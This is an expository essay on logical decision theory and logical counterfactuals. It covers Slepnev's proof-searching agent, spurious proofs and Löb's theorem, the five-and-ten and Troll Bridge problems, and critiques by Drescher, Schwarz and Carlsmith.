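The month before Nesov's post, Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a Reduction of "Could" Could Look Like*, had turned these ideas into a definite algorithm. Slepnev was another participant in the LessWrong discussions, and he described his agent as a formalization of Nesov's idea. It has the source code of both agent() and world(), and it works as follows:

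1. Go through every possible proof up to some maximum length. Keep each one that establishes a theorem of the form "agent() == A implies world() == U", where A is an action and U is a utility.
2. When the search ends, find the theorem with the largest U.
3. Return the A in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove the two theorems it needs from the code of world() alone. The first is that if agent() returns 1, Box B contains $1 million and world() returns 1,000,000. The second is that if agent() returns 2, Box B is empty and world() returns 1,000. The first theorem gives the larger value for world(), so the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

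This procedure is odd because it compares a real consequence with an implication that is true only because its premise is false. "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, whether or not Q is true, and logicians call such an implication vacuously true. The agent in fact returns 1, so "agent() == 2" is false. That makes "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000" vacuously true, along with "agent() == 2 implies world() == 7".

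However, the theorem that the agent acts on can't be vacuous, because the agent makes the first half true by returning 1. The second half must then be true as well, so world() returns 1,000,000. Nesov calls a pair of implications like this a "moral argument" for the action with the better outcome. Only the implication that the agent acts on is ever informative about the actual world.

Although the agent reasons from premises that are mostly false, it never proves two different payouts for the same action, as long as arithmetic is consistent and the length limit leaves room for a few extra steps. Suppose it proved both that returning 2 implies a payout of 1,000 and that returning 2 implies a payout of 2,000. The world can't return two different numbers, so returning 2 would imply a contradiction. A contradiction implies everything, so with a few more steps the agent could prove that returning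 2 implies a payout of a trillion. It would then return 2, which would make the premise true, and the axioms of arithmetic would have led to a real contradiction. Each option therefore looks to the agent like a coherent possible world, even though only one of them is possible.

The agent can't use this argument itself, because it would have to assume that its own proof system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. We can see from outside that the agent will take one box, but the agent can only finish its search and act on what it finds.

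The guarantee also covers only the action the agent takes. A provable figure for a rejected action can be far too low, because any statement about what happens if the agent takes that action is vacuously true when the agent doesn't take it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this a spurious proof.

### What the proof search adds

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested a simpler method. The agent could replace each call to agent() with a fixed number, run the world program, repeat this for every possible action, and return the number that gave the highest payout. In the first version of Newcomb's problem, this gives the same answer without any proofs, and Slepnev admitted that his algorithm adds little in such cases. His algorithm makes a difference in world2(), where the agent has to work out that agent2() returns the same value as agent() before it knows to replace that call too.

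Slepnev's agent also avoids the endless loop of two players who simulate each other, because it doesn't run any player's program. It checks a finite list of proofs, including proofs about programs that would take far longer to run, and then stops. If it finds no suitable theorem, it needs a default, and Slepnev suggested returning zero or choosing at random.

He designed the agent for problems he called "fair", where the payout depends only on what the agent returns. No agent could do well in every world that inspects its source code or times its deliberation, because such a world could penalize that agent specifically. There is now a proof that agents of this type do well on fair problems. *Improving the Modal UDT Optimality Result* considers a later version, modal UDT, which uses the logic of what formal systems can prove. If the payout provably depends only on the action, modal UDT does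 at least as well as any rival that can be written in the same logic, provided its proof system is strong enough to prove what the rival does and what payout the rival gets.

Slepnev called the scheme "completely impractical". The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. A commenter on his earlier post *AI Cooperation in Practice* (2010) estimated that an exhaustive search could cover proofs up to a length of about 50 on a home computer and about 500 on a computer the size of the universe. Slepnev had guessed that a proof of cooperation between two programs would have a length of about 10,000. He thought a more realistic agent would accept proofs from other people, for example by reading books on game theory.

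### Copies, equivalents and players who reason about you

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the world program contains the other player:

```
def game():
    return payoff(left(), right())
```

You are left(), and game() returns your payoff. Slepnev's agent has to determine what game() returns if left() cooperates and if left() defects. The payoffs are given, so it only has to establish what right() does in each case. The difficulty of doing so varies with how right() depends on you.

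| What the other player does | What you have to prove |
|---|---|
| Runs a copy of you | What it does with the copy's answer |
| Runs an equivalent program | That the two programs return the same answer |
| Only reasons about you | What it will manage to conclude about you, given each answer you might return |

Suppose that right() copies left()'s move by calling left() and returning the result. You can see this from the code of right() without knowing anything about how left() works. If left() cooperates, game() returns 5, and if left() defects, game() returns 1, so the agent cooperates.

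A player that runs a copy of you need not return your cooperation. Suppose instead that right() calls left() and does the opposite. Then you get 0 by cooperating and 6 by defecting, so you defect. In both cases, you completely control the other player's move.

Suppose right() is left() rewritten in another language, like Dai's S′. The agent must then prove one extra theorem, "left() == right()", after which the calculation is the same as for a copy.

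The agent has to be able to prove, within the length limit, that the two programs are equivalent. If it can't, it can still prove that cooperating gets it either 0 or 5, but that isn't a theorem of the form it is looking for. It may then find no suitable theorem and fall back on its default, even though the programs are equivalent. Slepnev calls the requirement that the equivalence be derivable from the code "a very strong condition", though he adds that programs can satisfy it. A line-by-line translation might be easy to recognize, but no procedure can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent.

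An agent's control over its twin can depend on how the twin is written. A commenter made a related point about the world program: even if two programs compute the same result, an agent with finite resources may be able to prove something about only one of them. Control in Nesov's sense therefore depends partly on what the agent can work out, which is awkward if you think of control as a relation between the two computations themselves.

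**A player who only reasons about you.** The player on the right again cooperates if it finds a proof that the left player cooperates, so the agent now needs to prove things about another player's proofs.

To show that cooperating earns 5, left() has to prove that if it cooperates, right() will find a proof that it does. But left() might cooperate without right() being able to prove it in the space available. If right() can check extremely long proofs, this is not a problem in principle, because writing out every step of a program's run proves what the program returns. But if right() relies on such a proof, it has more or less simulated left(). The interesting case is when the two players have similar limits and neither can write out the other's whole run.

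To show that defecting earns 1, the agent has to prove that if left() defects, right() won't find a proof that left() cooperates. This would follow if the other player's proof system were sound, since a sound system doesn't prove falsehoods, but the agent can't assume that it is. Slepnev had to explain this repeatedly to readers of *AI Cooperation in Practice* who assumed that one program could rely on the other's proofs. His maximizing agent could still cooperate without proving what defecting earns, as long as it could prove that cooperating earns 5.

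A player that only reasons about you also responds to how you reach your answer, not just to the answer itself. Suppose two versions of left() both cooperate, one through a single instruction and the other after an enormous search. A player with a modest limit on proof length may be able to prove that the first cooperates but not the second, so it would cooperate with the first and defect against the second. Because the payoff then depends on more than left()'s answer, Slepnev put Newcomb's problem among the fair problems and left out the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

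### Why the method doesn't extend to other agents

Slepnev said that his result explains only what it means for an agent to consider its own alternatives. He warned that the same method "will fail miserably" when an agent uses it to work out what a different agent will do.

An opponent that always defects shows why. Suppose that left() looks for theorems of the form "right() == cooperate implies game() == U". It can prove that right() defects, so "right() == cooperate" is false and implies everything. The agent can then prove that the other player's cooperation would earn it 5, 42, or a trillion. When the agent reasoned about its own actions, its readiness to act on absurd theorems protected it from them, because acting on one would have made its premise true. It has no such protection here, because it can't make the other player cooperate.

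Predicting another agent of the same type is hard too. Suppose you know that the other player can prove that cooperating gets it 5 and that defecting gets it 2. This isn't enough to conclude that it will cooperate. As one of Slepnev's readers pointed out, if its proof system is inconsistent, it might also prove that defecting gets it 42, in which case it would defect. To be sure that it will cooperate, you have to assume that its proof system is consistent, which you can't prove if you both use the same system.

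Identical players in a symmetric game can avoid the problem, because each only has to prove that both return the same move. Slepnev thought even slightly unequal payoffs would break this argument. The players would then be maximizing different quantities, and neither could assume the other's search would end the same way as its own.

Slepnev also had a more general reason for doubt. If some program could successfully maximize its own utility in every game, including games against itself, then two copies of it could play out any bargaining problem, and the result would be a uniquely correct way to divide the gains. Game theorists have long looked for such a solution, and he judged from their work that one was extremely unlikely to exist.

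Slepnev and Nesov described the existing successes differently. In *AI Cooperation in Practice*, Slepnev had argued that two different programs will cooperate if each cooperates on finding a proof that both return the same value. Nesov cited this as evidence that an agent can prove what it needs to in a real two-player game. Slepnev stressed that these programs never compare payoffs, and said the argument works because they are explicitly instructed to cooperate if they find the proof. Slepnev's description seems more accurate. The programs show that players can depend on each other through reasoning alone, but not that a general-purpose maximizer would discover and use this dependence.

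The need for proof is a serious restriction. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know how it works and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. They argue that this kind of dependence arises easily when others know something about how an agent decides and act on what they expect it to do. If the programmers do what they predict the agent will do, cooperating is the better choice, as it was with the 90% reliable S′. But Slepnev's agent looks for theorems, so it can't use a 90% chance, and it is hard to imagine a theorem about what a team of programmers will do.

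A commenter under Slepnev's post suggested that the agent could also use unproved assumptions. It would look for theorems of the form "X and agent() == A together imply world() == U", where X is any assumption, and give less weight to longer assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false", which is very short and implies any payout.

### Any structure that knows about you

Nesov had made a much broader claim in the 2009 LessWrong discussions, that you can control any mathematical structure, provided that each of you knows about the other. If the structure is an agent, the two of you can trade without meeting, each behaving as the other prefers. He later added that you can control any logical theory that defines some quantity, not just a program, as long as you can prove how the quantity depends on your decision.

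*Ambient Control of the Arithmetical Hierarchy*, a later LessWrong post, takes this to an extreme. It concludes that an agent controls some of the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly generated program eventually halts. These digits encode which programs halt, and the agent is itself a program, so if its decision affects whether it halts, it also affects some of the digits. But the agent would find it very hard to work out which digits those are, or to get anything useful from them.

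In reply to that post, Nesov gave a stricter condition for control: "You control things to the extent their dependence on your actions controls your actions." A superintelligent player may know all about you, and its move may depend on yours, but you can use that dependence only if you can predict its response to each of your possible moves. Nesov thought you probably couldn't unless it let you. He also didn't understand how the situation looks to the stronger player. Its opponent might be just a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and he asked how anyone could let a piece of paper control their decision. His tentative answer was that the stronger player is really dealing with whoever wrote on the paper.

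Under this stricter condition, each player must know about the other and must also find, before it decides, the particular implications that connect its own move to the other's. To trade, each player must also be able to establish that the other will keep its side if and only if it keeps its own, and they must settle on the same trade when several would benefit both. Nesov didn't show that players who know about each other will generally manage this. He did recognize that you can't use information that only you have, which is the limit the spaceship example illustrates.

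Soares, in *Notes on Can You Control the Past*, takes a narrower view, on which rational cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma requires your decision algorithm to run in more than one place. The algorithm is much smaller than your whole mind, so the other player can run it without being a copy of you. As a first approximation, Soares says, you can control what happens after each place where your algorithm runs, and nothing before the earliest of them. If what matters is the function computed, an equivalent program also counts as running your algorithm. It is less clear whether a player runs it if they prove in a few lines that you will cooperate, without going through the steps that lead you to do so. Soares's view requires an answer to that question. Nesov's doesn't, because his agent considers only what it can infer about the other player's move.

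## What would have happened if the algorithm had answered otherwise

Nesov's agent decides how to act by working out what follows from each output it might return, although all but one of those outputs are impossible. Suppose that left() and right() are twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma and that left() returns "cooperate". It did so partly because it accepted that if left() returned "defect", right() would defect too. Anyone who says afterwards that defecting would have been worse relies on the same claim. That claim is now a logical counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if a deterministic computation returned an output that it does not return.

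"left() returns *defect*" is false in the same way as "678 × 987 = 669,168". It contradicts the program's code, and no change in the universe's history would make it true. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If P is both true and false, then "P or Q" is true for any Q because P is true, and Q must then be true because P is false. So "left() returns *defect*" implies that right() defects, that right() cooperates, and that each player gets a trillion. All three implications are true, so the agent can't use logic alone to decide which one to act on.

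Philosophers face a milder problem with human choices. As Gallow (2022) explains in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, if the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories must deny one of two plausible claims about what would have happened if you had chosen differently: that no law would have been broken, and that the universe would still have begun in the same way. Gallow offers a theory that keeps both. But even someone who gives one up can describe a consistent universe in which you chose differently, with a different past or slightly different laws, whereas no universe contains a correct run of left() that returns "defect".

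People seem to reason well about mathematical impossibilities. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the example of P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can work out how the internet's encryption would fail if P = NP, and this reasoning would seem just as good after somebody proved that P ≠ NP. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method that a decision theory could use to evaluate such suppositions.

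### True beliefs are not enough

A comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* shows that an agent can choose badly even if everything it believes about its options is true. The agent faces this world:

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

It should return 1. Suppose that it relies on a module that assigns probabilities to logical statements, like Dai's mathematical intuition, and that the module gives 99% to each of these:

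- agent() == 1 implies world() == 1
- agent() == 2 implies world() == 5

The agent expects about 1 from the first action and about 5 from the second, so it returns 2 and gets 5. The second implication is then true because world() returns 5, and the first is vacuously true because agent() didn't return 1. The commenter had once hoped to grade such modules by how much probability they gave to false statements. This module would get an excellent grade, even though relying on it leaves the agent with 995 less than it could have had.

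Someone replied that a module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because a true statement need not be provable. An agent can prove from the code of world() that action 1 yields 1,000. Nothing in that code supports the figure of 1, which is true only because of the choice it brings about. Insisting on proofs would not make an agent safe, because it can also prove some misleading implications by an argument that depends on its own decision.

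### Löb's theorem

The argument depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Fix a proof system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and write □P for "P is provable in this system". Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself:

□(□P → P) → □P

The system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising because it seems that a sensible system should accept that statement for every P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction, since the statement then means that the system is consistent.

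To prove Löb's theorem, assume that the system proves □P → P. By a standard trick of self-reference, you can write a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". The system can then reason as follows:

1. If L is provable, so is "if L is provable, then P", since the two are equivalent.
2. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable, because the system can check the proof.
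3. Therefore, if L is provable, P is provable.
4. By the assumption, if P is provable, P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. Line 4 is L. The system has now proved L, so L is provable, and P follows by line 4.

### The five-and-ten problem

You can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and you care only about money. *Embedded Agency* gives a plausible-looking agent that takes the $5:

```
def universe():
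    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5

def agent():
    search at length for a proof that
        agent() == 5 implies universe() == x, and
        agent() == 10 implies universe() == y
    if there is one with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

You would expect the search to find no proof that favors the $5, so that the agent takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". Suppose P is provable. Then a long enough search will find a proof of P, or of another comparison that favors the $5, so the agent takes the $5 and gets 5. This makes the first half of P true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So if P is provable, it is true.

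All of that follows from the two programs' code, so the system can prove it and therefore, by Löb's theorem, can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would earn nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. More thinking doesn't help, because everything the agent has proved is true.

This agent is biased, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. A fairer agent would act on whichever full comparison it proved first. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the $10, since the correct comparison has a very short proof. But if you rewrite universe() to return the same values after a long and complicated calculation, a proof of the correct comparison has to work through that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it. According to *Embedded Agency*,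 the shortest proof will then be spurious.

Slepnev's maximizing agent does better in simple worlds because it doesn't stop at the first comparison it proves, and "taking 10 earns 10" is easy to prove from the code. The agent never proves two different payouts for the same action, so proving this one rules out a spurious proof that taking 10 earns some other amount. This works only if the proof of the true payout is within the agent's length limit.

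### Proofs that make themselves true

Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs threaten UDT. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, then gave a clear example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012). Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The agent checks a proof supplied by another program, Q, rather than searching for one itself. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

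Q searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. If this statement is provable, Q will find a proof, the agent will accept it and take action 1, and the statement will be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. The agent checks every line of the proof, finds no error, and gets 5 instead of 10.

Nesov commented that Q is dangerous because it ignores honest proofs and the agent acts on what Q supplies. He joked that such an adviser "can argue you into doing anything at all". Slepnev was more worried about accidents. If the branch that pays 10 takes a long time to compute, a program that merely looks first at actions with short proofs may find the spurious proof. If that branch pays 0 instead, the agent will do the right thing for a spurious reason, so nobody testing it would notice the problem.

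A commenter asked whether a world could be written so that even an agent that checks proofs in order of length would find a particular spurious proof first. Slepnev didn't know. Another commenter tried several constructions, and Slepnev questioned each one. The difficulty was that the agent might find some other comparison before the intended one, and then the inference from "provable" to "true" would fail.

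### Doing whatever you prove you won't do

In one remedy, before the agent compares anything, it looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Participants in the LessWrong discussions called this "playing chicken with the universe".

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove from the code that taking 10 earns 10. If it could also prove that taking 10 earns 0, it could combine the two and prove that it doesn't take 10. The rule would then make it take 10, so the proof system would have proved a falsehood about a simple program. Therefore, if the system is consistent and the search has room for the extra steps, the agent can't find a spurious proof that taking 10 earns 0. The rule prevents such proofs without ever being triggered, because it would be triggered if the agent proved that it doesn't take 10.

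If the system did turn out to be inconsistent, the rule would make the agent do exactly what it had ruled out, however harmful. In the version for agents that work with probabilities, *Embedded Agency* suggests that the agent should take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This has a more ordinary drawback, which is that the agent does sometimes take bad actions to learn what they lead to.

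An algorithm that learns from its own random actions may also learn the wrong thing. Suppose you apply for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read your source code. If you steal on a rare random impulse, the interviewer may fail to foresee it or may forgive a single lapse, so stealing looks profitable. But if you were disposed to steal routinely, you wouldn't get the job. Logical control over another player depends on how that player responds to what it can predict, and you can learn little about that from an unpredictable act.

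### Surgery, and what moves with the node

Yudkowsky's solution was surgery, which sets the output of the agent's computation and recalculates only what lies downstream. He explains why in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). Suppose action A7 is worth 7 and action A6 is worth 6. After evaluating A7, the agent considers A6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose A6. I always choose the best action, and I know that A7 is worth 7, so A6 must be worth at least 7." This inference follows from the supposition but contradicts the fact that A6 is worth 6. Surgery blocks the inference by cutting the link between the output and the reasoning that normally produces it.

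A player who wants to control another player's move needs to know what depends on its own algorithm's output, as well as what determines that output. Gary Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means for a computation D to depend on the agent's computation C. Yudkowsky answered that D depends on C if supposing an output for C lets us infer something new about D's output.

Drescher (2010) showed in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* that this definition lets an agent control the digits of π. The example modifies a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor picks an enormous number *i* and tells it to you. You can't compute the *i*th digit of π, so you think there is a 10% chance that it is zero. The predictor puts $1 million in the large box if exactly one of two statements is true: that you would take only the large box on seeing it full, and that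 the *i*th digit is zero.

| | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| **You would take only the large box** | Empty | Full |
| **You would take both boxes** | Full | Empty |

You look, and the large box is full. You can infer from the table that the digit isn't zero if you take only that box, and that it is zero if you take both. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on your choice, so if you badly want it to be zero, you should take both boxes. But you obviously have no control over the digit. Over many trials with different digits, 10% of the digits are zero whichever choice people make.

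An agent that chooses whole policies, like Dai's, avoids this mistake. Before it looks at the box, it gives the digit a 10% chance of being zero under either policy, so its preference about the digit doesn't affect which policy it chooses. The policy of taking only the large box when it is full yields the million 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the policy of taking both.

Drescher's question is harder to avoid. Yudkowsky proposed two repairs. The first was a complete graph of mathematics showing which facts make others true. The second, which he preferred, was to separate what you learn by reasoning from what you learn by observation. You know that exactly one of the statements is true only because you looked in a box, so the contents of the box should be a node downstream of both your choice and the digit. Surgery on your choice then changes the contents of the box but not the digit.

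Drescher doubted that reasoning could be kept separate from observation. If you read on a screen that an automatic theorem prover has proved a conjecture, you have learned some mathematics by observation. The predictor might also have simulated the whole universe and told you, as a mathematical result, that the universe's laws lead to a full box. Drescher also thought the proposal was circular, because the arrows were supposed to show what depends on what, but you need to know that before you can draw them. Yudkowsky admitted that he was still thinking it through. He granted that the agent's output is as constant as the digit, and that changing either makes the model equally inconsistent.

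The discussion produced a useful test for two-player games, in which Omega tells you that you and another player, X, will make the same move in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some commenters thought you should cooperate, since only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are left. Yudkowsky disagreed, because X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and Omega might have worked out both moves and seen that they matched. Another commenter compared this to Omega telling you that your answer will match some digit of π, which doesn't let you choose the digit.

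In Yudkowsky's view, you control X only if the correlation doesn't come from somebody having already computed your move. You control X if you can see from the two programs' code that they must agree, before anyone knows what either will output, but not if you know they agree only from somebody having run both and compared the results. This rule seems right about the piece of paper, but Yudkowsky conceded that it looked somewhat ad hoc.

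Partial dependence is also a problem for surgery. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who copies your move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. You can draw a suitable graph by hand, with arrows to the opponent's move from your algorithm and from a source of randomness. But nobody has a general procedure for producing such graphs, and it is even less clear what to draw for an opponent who acts on a rough model of you. *Embedded Agency* reports the idea that you have full logical control over exact copies of yourself and that this control falls off sharply as the correlation weakens, then asks how this is supposed to work.

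### What the agent can prove

An agent that searches for proofs doesn't need a graph. It treats "if I returned *a*, the outcome would be *o*" as meaning that it can prove the outcome is *o* from the assumption that it returns *a*. Soares and Fallenstein state an idealized version, in which the agent can check whether a proof of any length exists. For each outcome, from best to worst, the agent checks its actions in turn and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome.

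In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here, the algorithm first looks for a proof that one of its actions earns 6. There is no such proof for cooperating, and none for defecting, because if it defects its twin defects too. It then looks for a proof that an action earns 5, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

This works for the same reason it did with Slepnev's agent. Unless the best outcome is available, the agent can't prove that it won't take some action, so the implications it finds are genuine.

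For other programs, the method gives absurd results. Suppose a program's only instruction is to return "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". The method may select "Medium" as the program's best option, because the program provably doesn't return "Medium", so its returning "Medium" implies a payout of 3. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it should count as an agent with options at all.

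This is a narrow account of logical counterfactuals, though it may be all that a decision requires. It covers only the agent's own options, as Slepnev warned, and it stops making sense even for those once the agent has acted and knows what it did. Someone who wants to say that left() was right to cooperate, because defecting would have earned it 1, will need a different account.

### Conditional probability and the Troll Bridge

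Most players can't prove much about each other and have to use probabilities. An agent could ask how likely each outcome is given that it returns *a*, which is the most natural reading of Dai's scheme. But if the agent knows its decision, this probability is undefined for the actions it won't take. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't do A.

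An agent that hasn't finished thinking is usually uncertain what it will do, so it can condition on each action without dividing by zero. But its conditional probabilities may still be unreasonable. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, you almost always take the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged your circuits. Given that you go right, you are probably insane, and many other bad things will follow. So you keep going left, even if the right path is better.

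The same thing can destroy cooperation between twins. Suppose both are nearly certain to cooperate, but each has a tiny, independent chance of a fault that makes it defect. When one twin considers defecting, the most likely explanation is a fault of its own, in which case the other still cooperates, so defecting appears to earn 6. If the twins shared a source of faults, the other would defect too, and defecting would appear to earn 1. cousin_it made this point to a commenter who wanted to eliminate spurious proofs by adding randomness. Sharing the randomness amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, so an agent with independent randomness still has to solve the original logical problem.

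*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on learning agents, also relies on beliefs that link an agent's behavior to that of similar players. Such an agent could learn from experience that its twin tends to match it. But it can't use a conditional belief to evaluate an action it is certain not to take.

The Troll Bridge problem, which Abram Demski described on LessWrong in 2019, shows that Löb's theorem can also mislead agents that use probabilities. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10. A troll under the bridge understands how the agent works and blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a random experiment or a fault in its reasoning. If the agent crosses because it expects crossing to be better than staying, the troll does nothing.

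The agent chooses by conditional expected value, and it accepts whatever it can prove. Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up". Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent is certain that it would lose 10 by crossing, so if it crosses, it does so for some reason other than expected gain. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so P is true. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent is therefore certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it doesn't cross.

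If the agent crosses as an experiment, the troll blows up the bridge, which appears to confirm the agent's belief that crossing is unsafe. But an agent that expected to cross safely would have done so. The problem isn't fair by Slepnev's standard, because the troll punishes the agent for its reasons and not just its action. By the same standard, a Prisoner's Dilemma against a player who reasons about your program isn't fair either.

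### Conditionals about impossible things

On the standard philosophical account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most like ours where A happens. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds and the statement is automatically true. So if left() cannot defect, "if left() had defected, right() would have defected" and "if left() had defected, right() would have cooperated" are both true, which doesn't help a player choose.

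Many philosophers think that some of these statements are false, and mathematical practice supports their view. In a 1958 textbook on computability, Martin Davis introduced part of the subject by asking of a problem, "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" No algorithm can solve many of these problems, but the question still has right and wrong answers because mathematicians give it an exact meaning. They imagine an oracle that supplies solutions to P on request and ask what a program could do with its help.

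A decision theorist could also treat the agent's output as something an oracle supplies. But then a new answer reaches a program only where that program queries the oracle. If right() calls left(), it will respond to the change. If right() is an equivalent program in another language, it makes no such query, so its output stays the same. Nesov warned against this mistake of noticing only the dependence that is visible in the code.

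A more general approach adds impossible worlds, where the laws of logic or arithmetic fail, and ranks them by their similarity to ours. For twins, the disagreement remains, but it is now about which impossible world is more like ours. In one, left() defects and its exact copy still cooperates, while in another, both defect. Lewis's intuitions favor the first and Yudkowsky's favor the second, and the theory allows either ranking. Soares and Fallenstein raise much the same difficulty when they ask which laws of logic are violated if an algorithm returns something other than its output, and how the violation affects other algorithms.

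### Schwarz's objection and alternative

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a journal and later published most of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He complains that the theory requires agents to suppose a mathematical falsehood but doesn't explain how to calculate what follows, even though everything it recommends depends on that calculation.

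Schwarz's first worry is that FDT gets no help from the way mathematicians suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction. They suppose, for example, that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT worked that way, then had it recommended taking both boxes, the second box would have contained a million dollars and also a round square. This objection is decisive against reading FDT's suppositions as ordinary implications. Agents that search for proofs avoid it only because they don't know what they will do.

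The second worry is that the agent's probabilities would no longer be coherent. An agent that supposes a false output for its algorithm is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. A coherent probability function that assigns probability 1 to some statements must also assign probability 1 to everything they imply. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a standard theorem justifying causal decision theory carries over to their theory, and the theorem requires coherence. But anyone who is unsure what 678 × 987 equals is already incoherent, so every agent with limited time to think has the same problem.

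Schwarz also asks whether FDT's answers to other decision problems stay the same when you suppose that it had answered one problem differently. If they don't, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The formula in *Functional Decision Theory* narrows the supposition to the output for one particular set of beliefs and observations, but it doesn't specify what happens to the output for a slightly different set.

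Schwarz suggests supposing instead that "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so you can ask what would happen if you were one of them without contradicting arithmetic. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post about Pearl's graphs, describes a similar approach, in which an agent performs surgery on its own "innards". Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because if it had one-boxing innards, Omega would have detected them when scanning its brain and filled Box B.

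The alternative, supposing only that you are a different kind of agent, works well when the other player has examined you, because that player would have seen something different. It also gives a sensible answer in a case Schwarz uses against FDT. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist and be miserable. So under FDT you should have children. If you suppose only that you are the kind of agent who doesn't have children, your father's decision stays the same and you can avoid the misery.

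For the same reason, the alternative doesn't produce cooperation between twins. If the calculator on Mars had been built to work out a different sum, the one on Venus would still show 56,088. Similarly, if you had been the kind of agent who cooperates, a twin in another room who never examined you would be no different. So under the alternative, you should hold its move fixed and defect. You can avoid this by supposing that both of you are the kind of agent who cooperates, but then you have to say who else the supposition covers, which is Drescher's question about which other computations change. It might cover your father, or a stranger's program that happens to be equivalent to yours.

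Supposing that you are a different kind of agent is also ambiguous. Many programs return "cooperate", and a player who reasons about your code may not treat them all the same way.

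## Whether this is control, and when two players share a computation

Drescher's question about which other computations change with yours is easiest to answer when the other player is an exact copy. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) asks you to imagine that you are a deterministic AI system that wants money for itself and does not care about its copies. Somebody makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away, and shows you both the same simulated room, with a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can send the other $1 million or take $1,000. Light from your room cannot reach the copy before it chooses.

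If you want certain words to appear on the copy's whiteboard, you only have to write them on yours. If someone offers you $10 million to make the two boards differ, you will fail, because the copy thinks of every trick you think of. Carlsmith finds it "totally crazy" to defect here, and he thinks the case shows that causal decision theory is wrong.

His argument has four steps:

1. You and the other player run one computation on one input.
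2. By deciding, you settle the output of that computation.
3. So by deciding, you settle what the other player does.
4. What you settle by deciding should count when you choose.

With the payoffs used here, anyone who accepts all four steps compares 5 with 1 and cooperates. Each step has its critics.

### Settling an output that already has a value

Suppose the copying happened on Monday and you both choose on Friday. There was already an answer on Monday to what your Monday state would do given Friday's inputs, so it seems too late on Friday for your decision to settle anything.

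This resembles an old argument against free will. If the past and the laws of nature allow only one of your options, then freedom to take either would mean freedom to choose the past or the laws, which nobody has. Carlsmith accepts the inference but, as a compatibilist, thinks people can choose freely in a deterministic world. He concludes that since you are free to choose, and only one choice fits the past, you must in some sense choose what the past was like.

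Carlsmith adds that you control the past here without changing it, as in Yudkowsky's example of the raised hand. You decide which choice Monday's state was always going to lead to. If you find an untouched backup from Monday and run it on the same inputs, it will do what you did. In a deterministic world you can't change the future either, yet people still say they control whether they eat a sandwich. The objection would therefore rule out ordinary control as well as logical control, and causal decision theorists need ordinary control too.

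In his published notes to Carlsmith, Soares criticized the same step for a different reason. He agreed that the output gets settled but denied that the person settles it. When Carlsmith asked whether you control the output of your algorithm, Soares answered that "the algorithm controls the output of me". He wrote that he can't make his decision theory take both boxes, however hard he tries.

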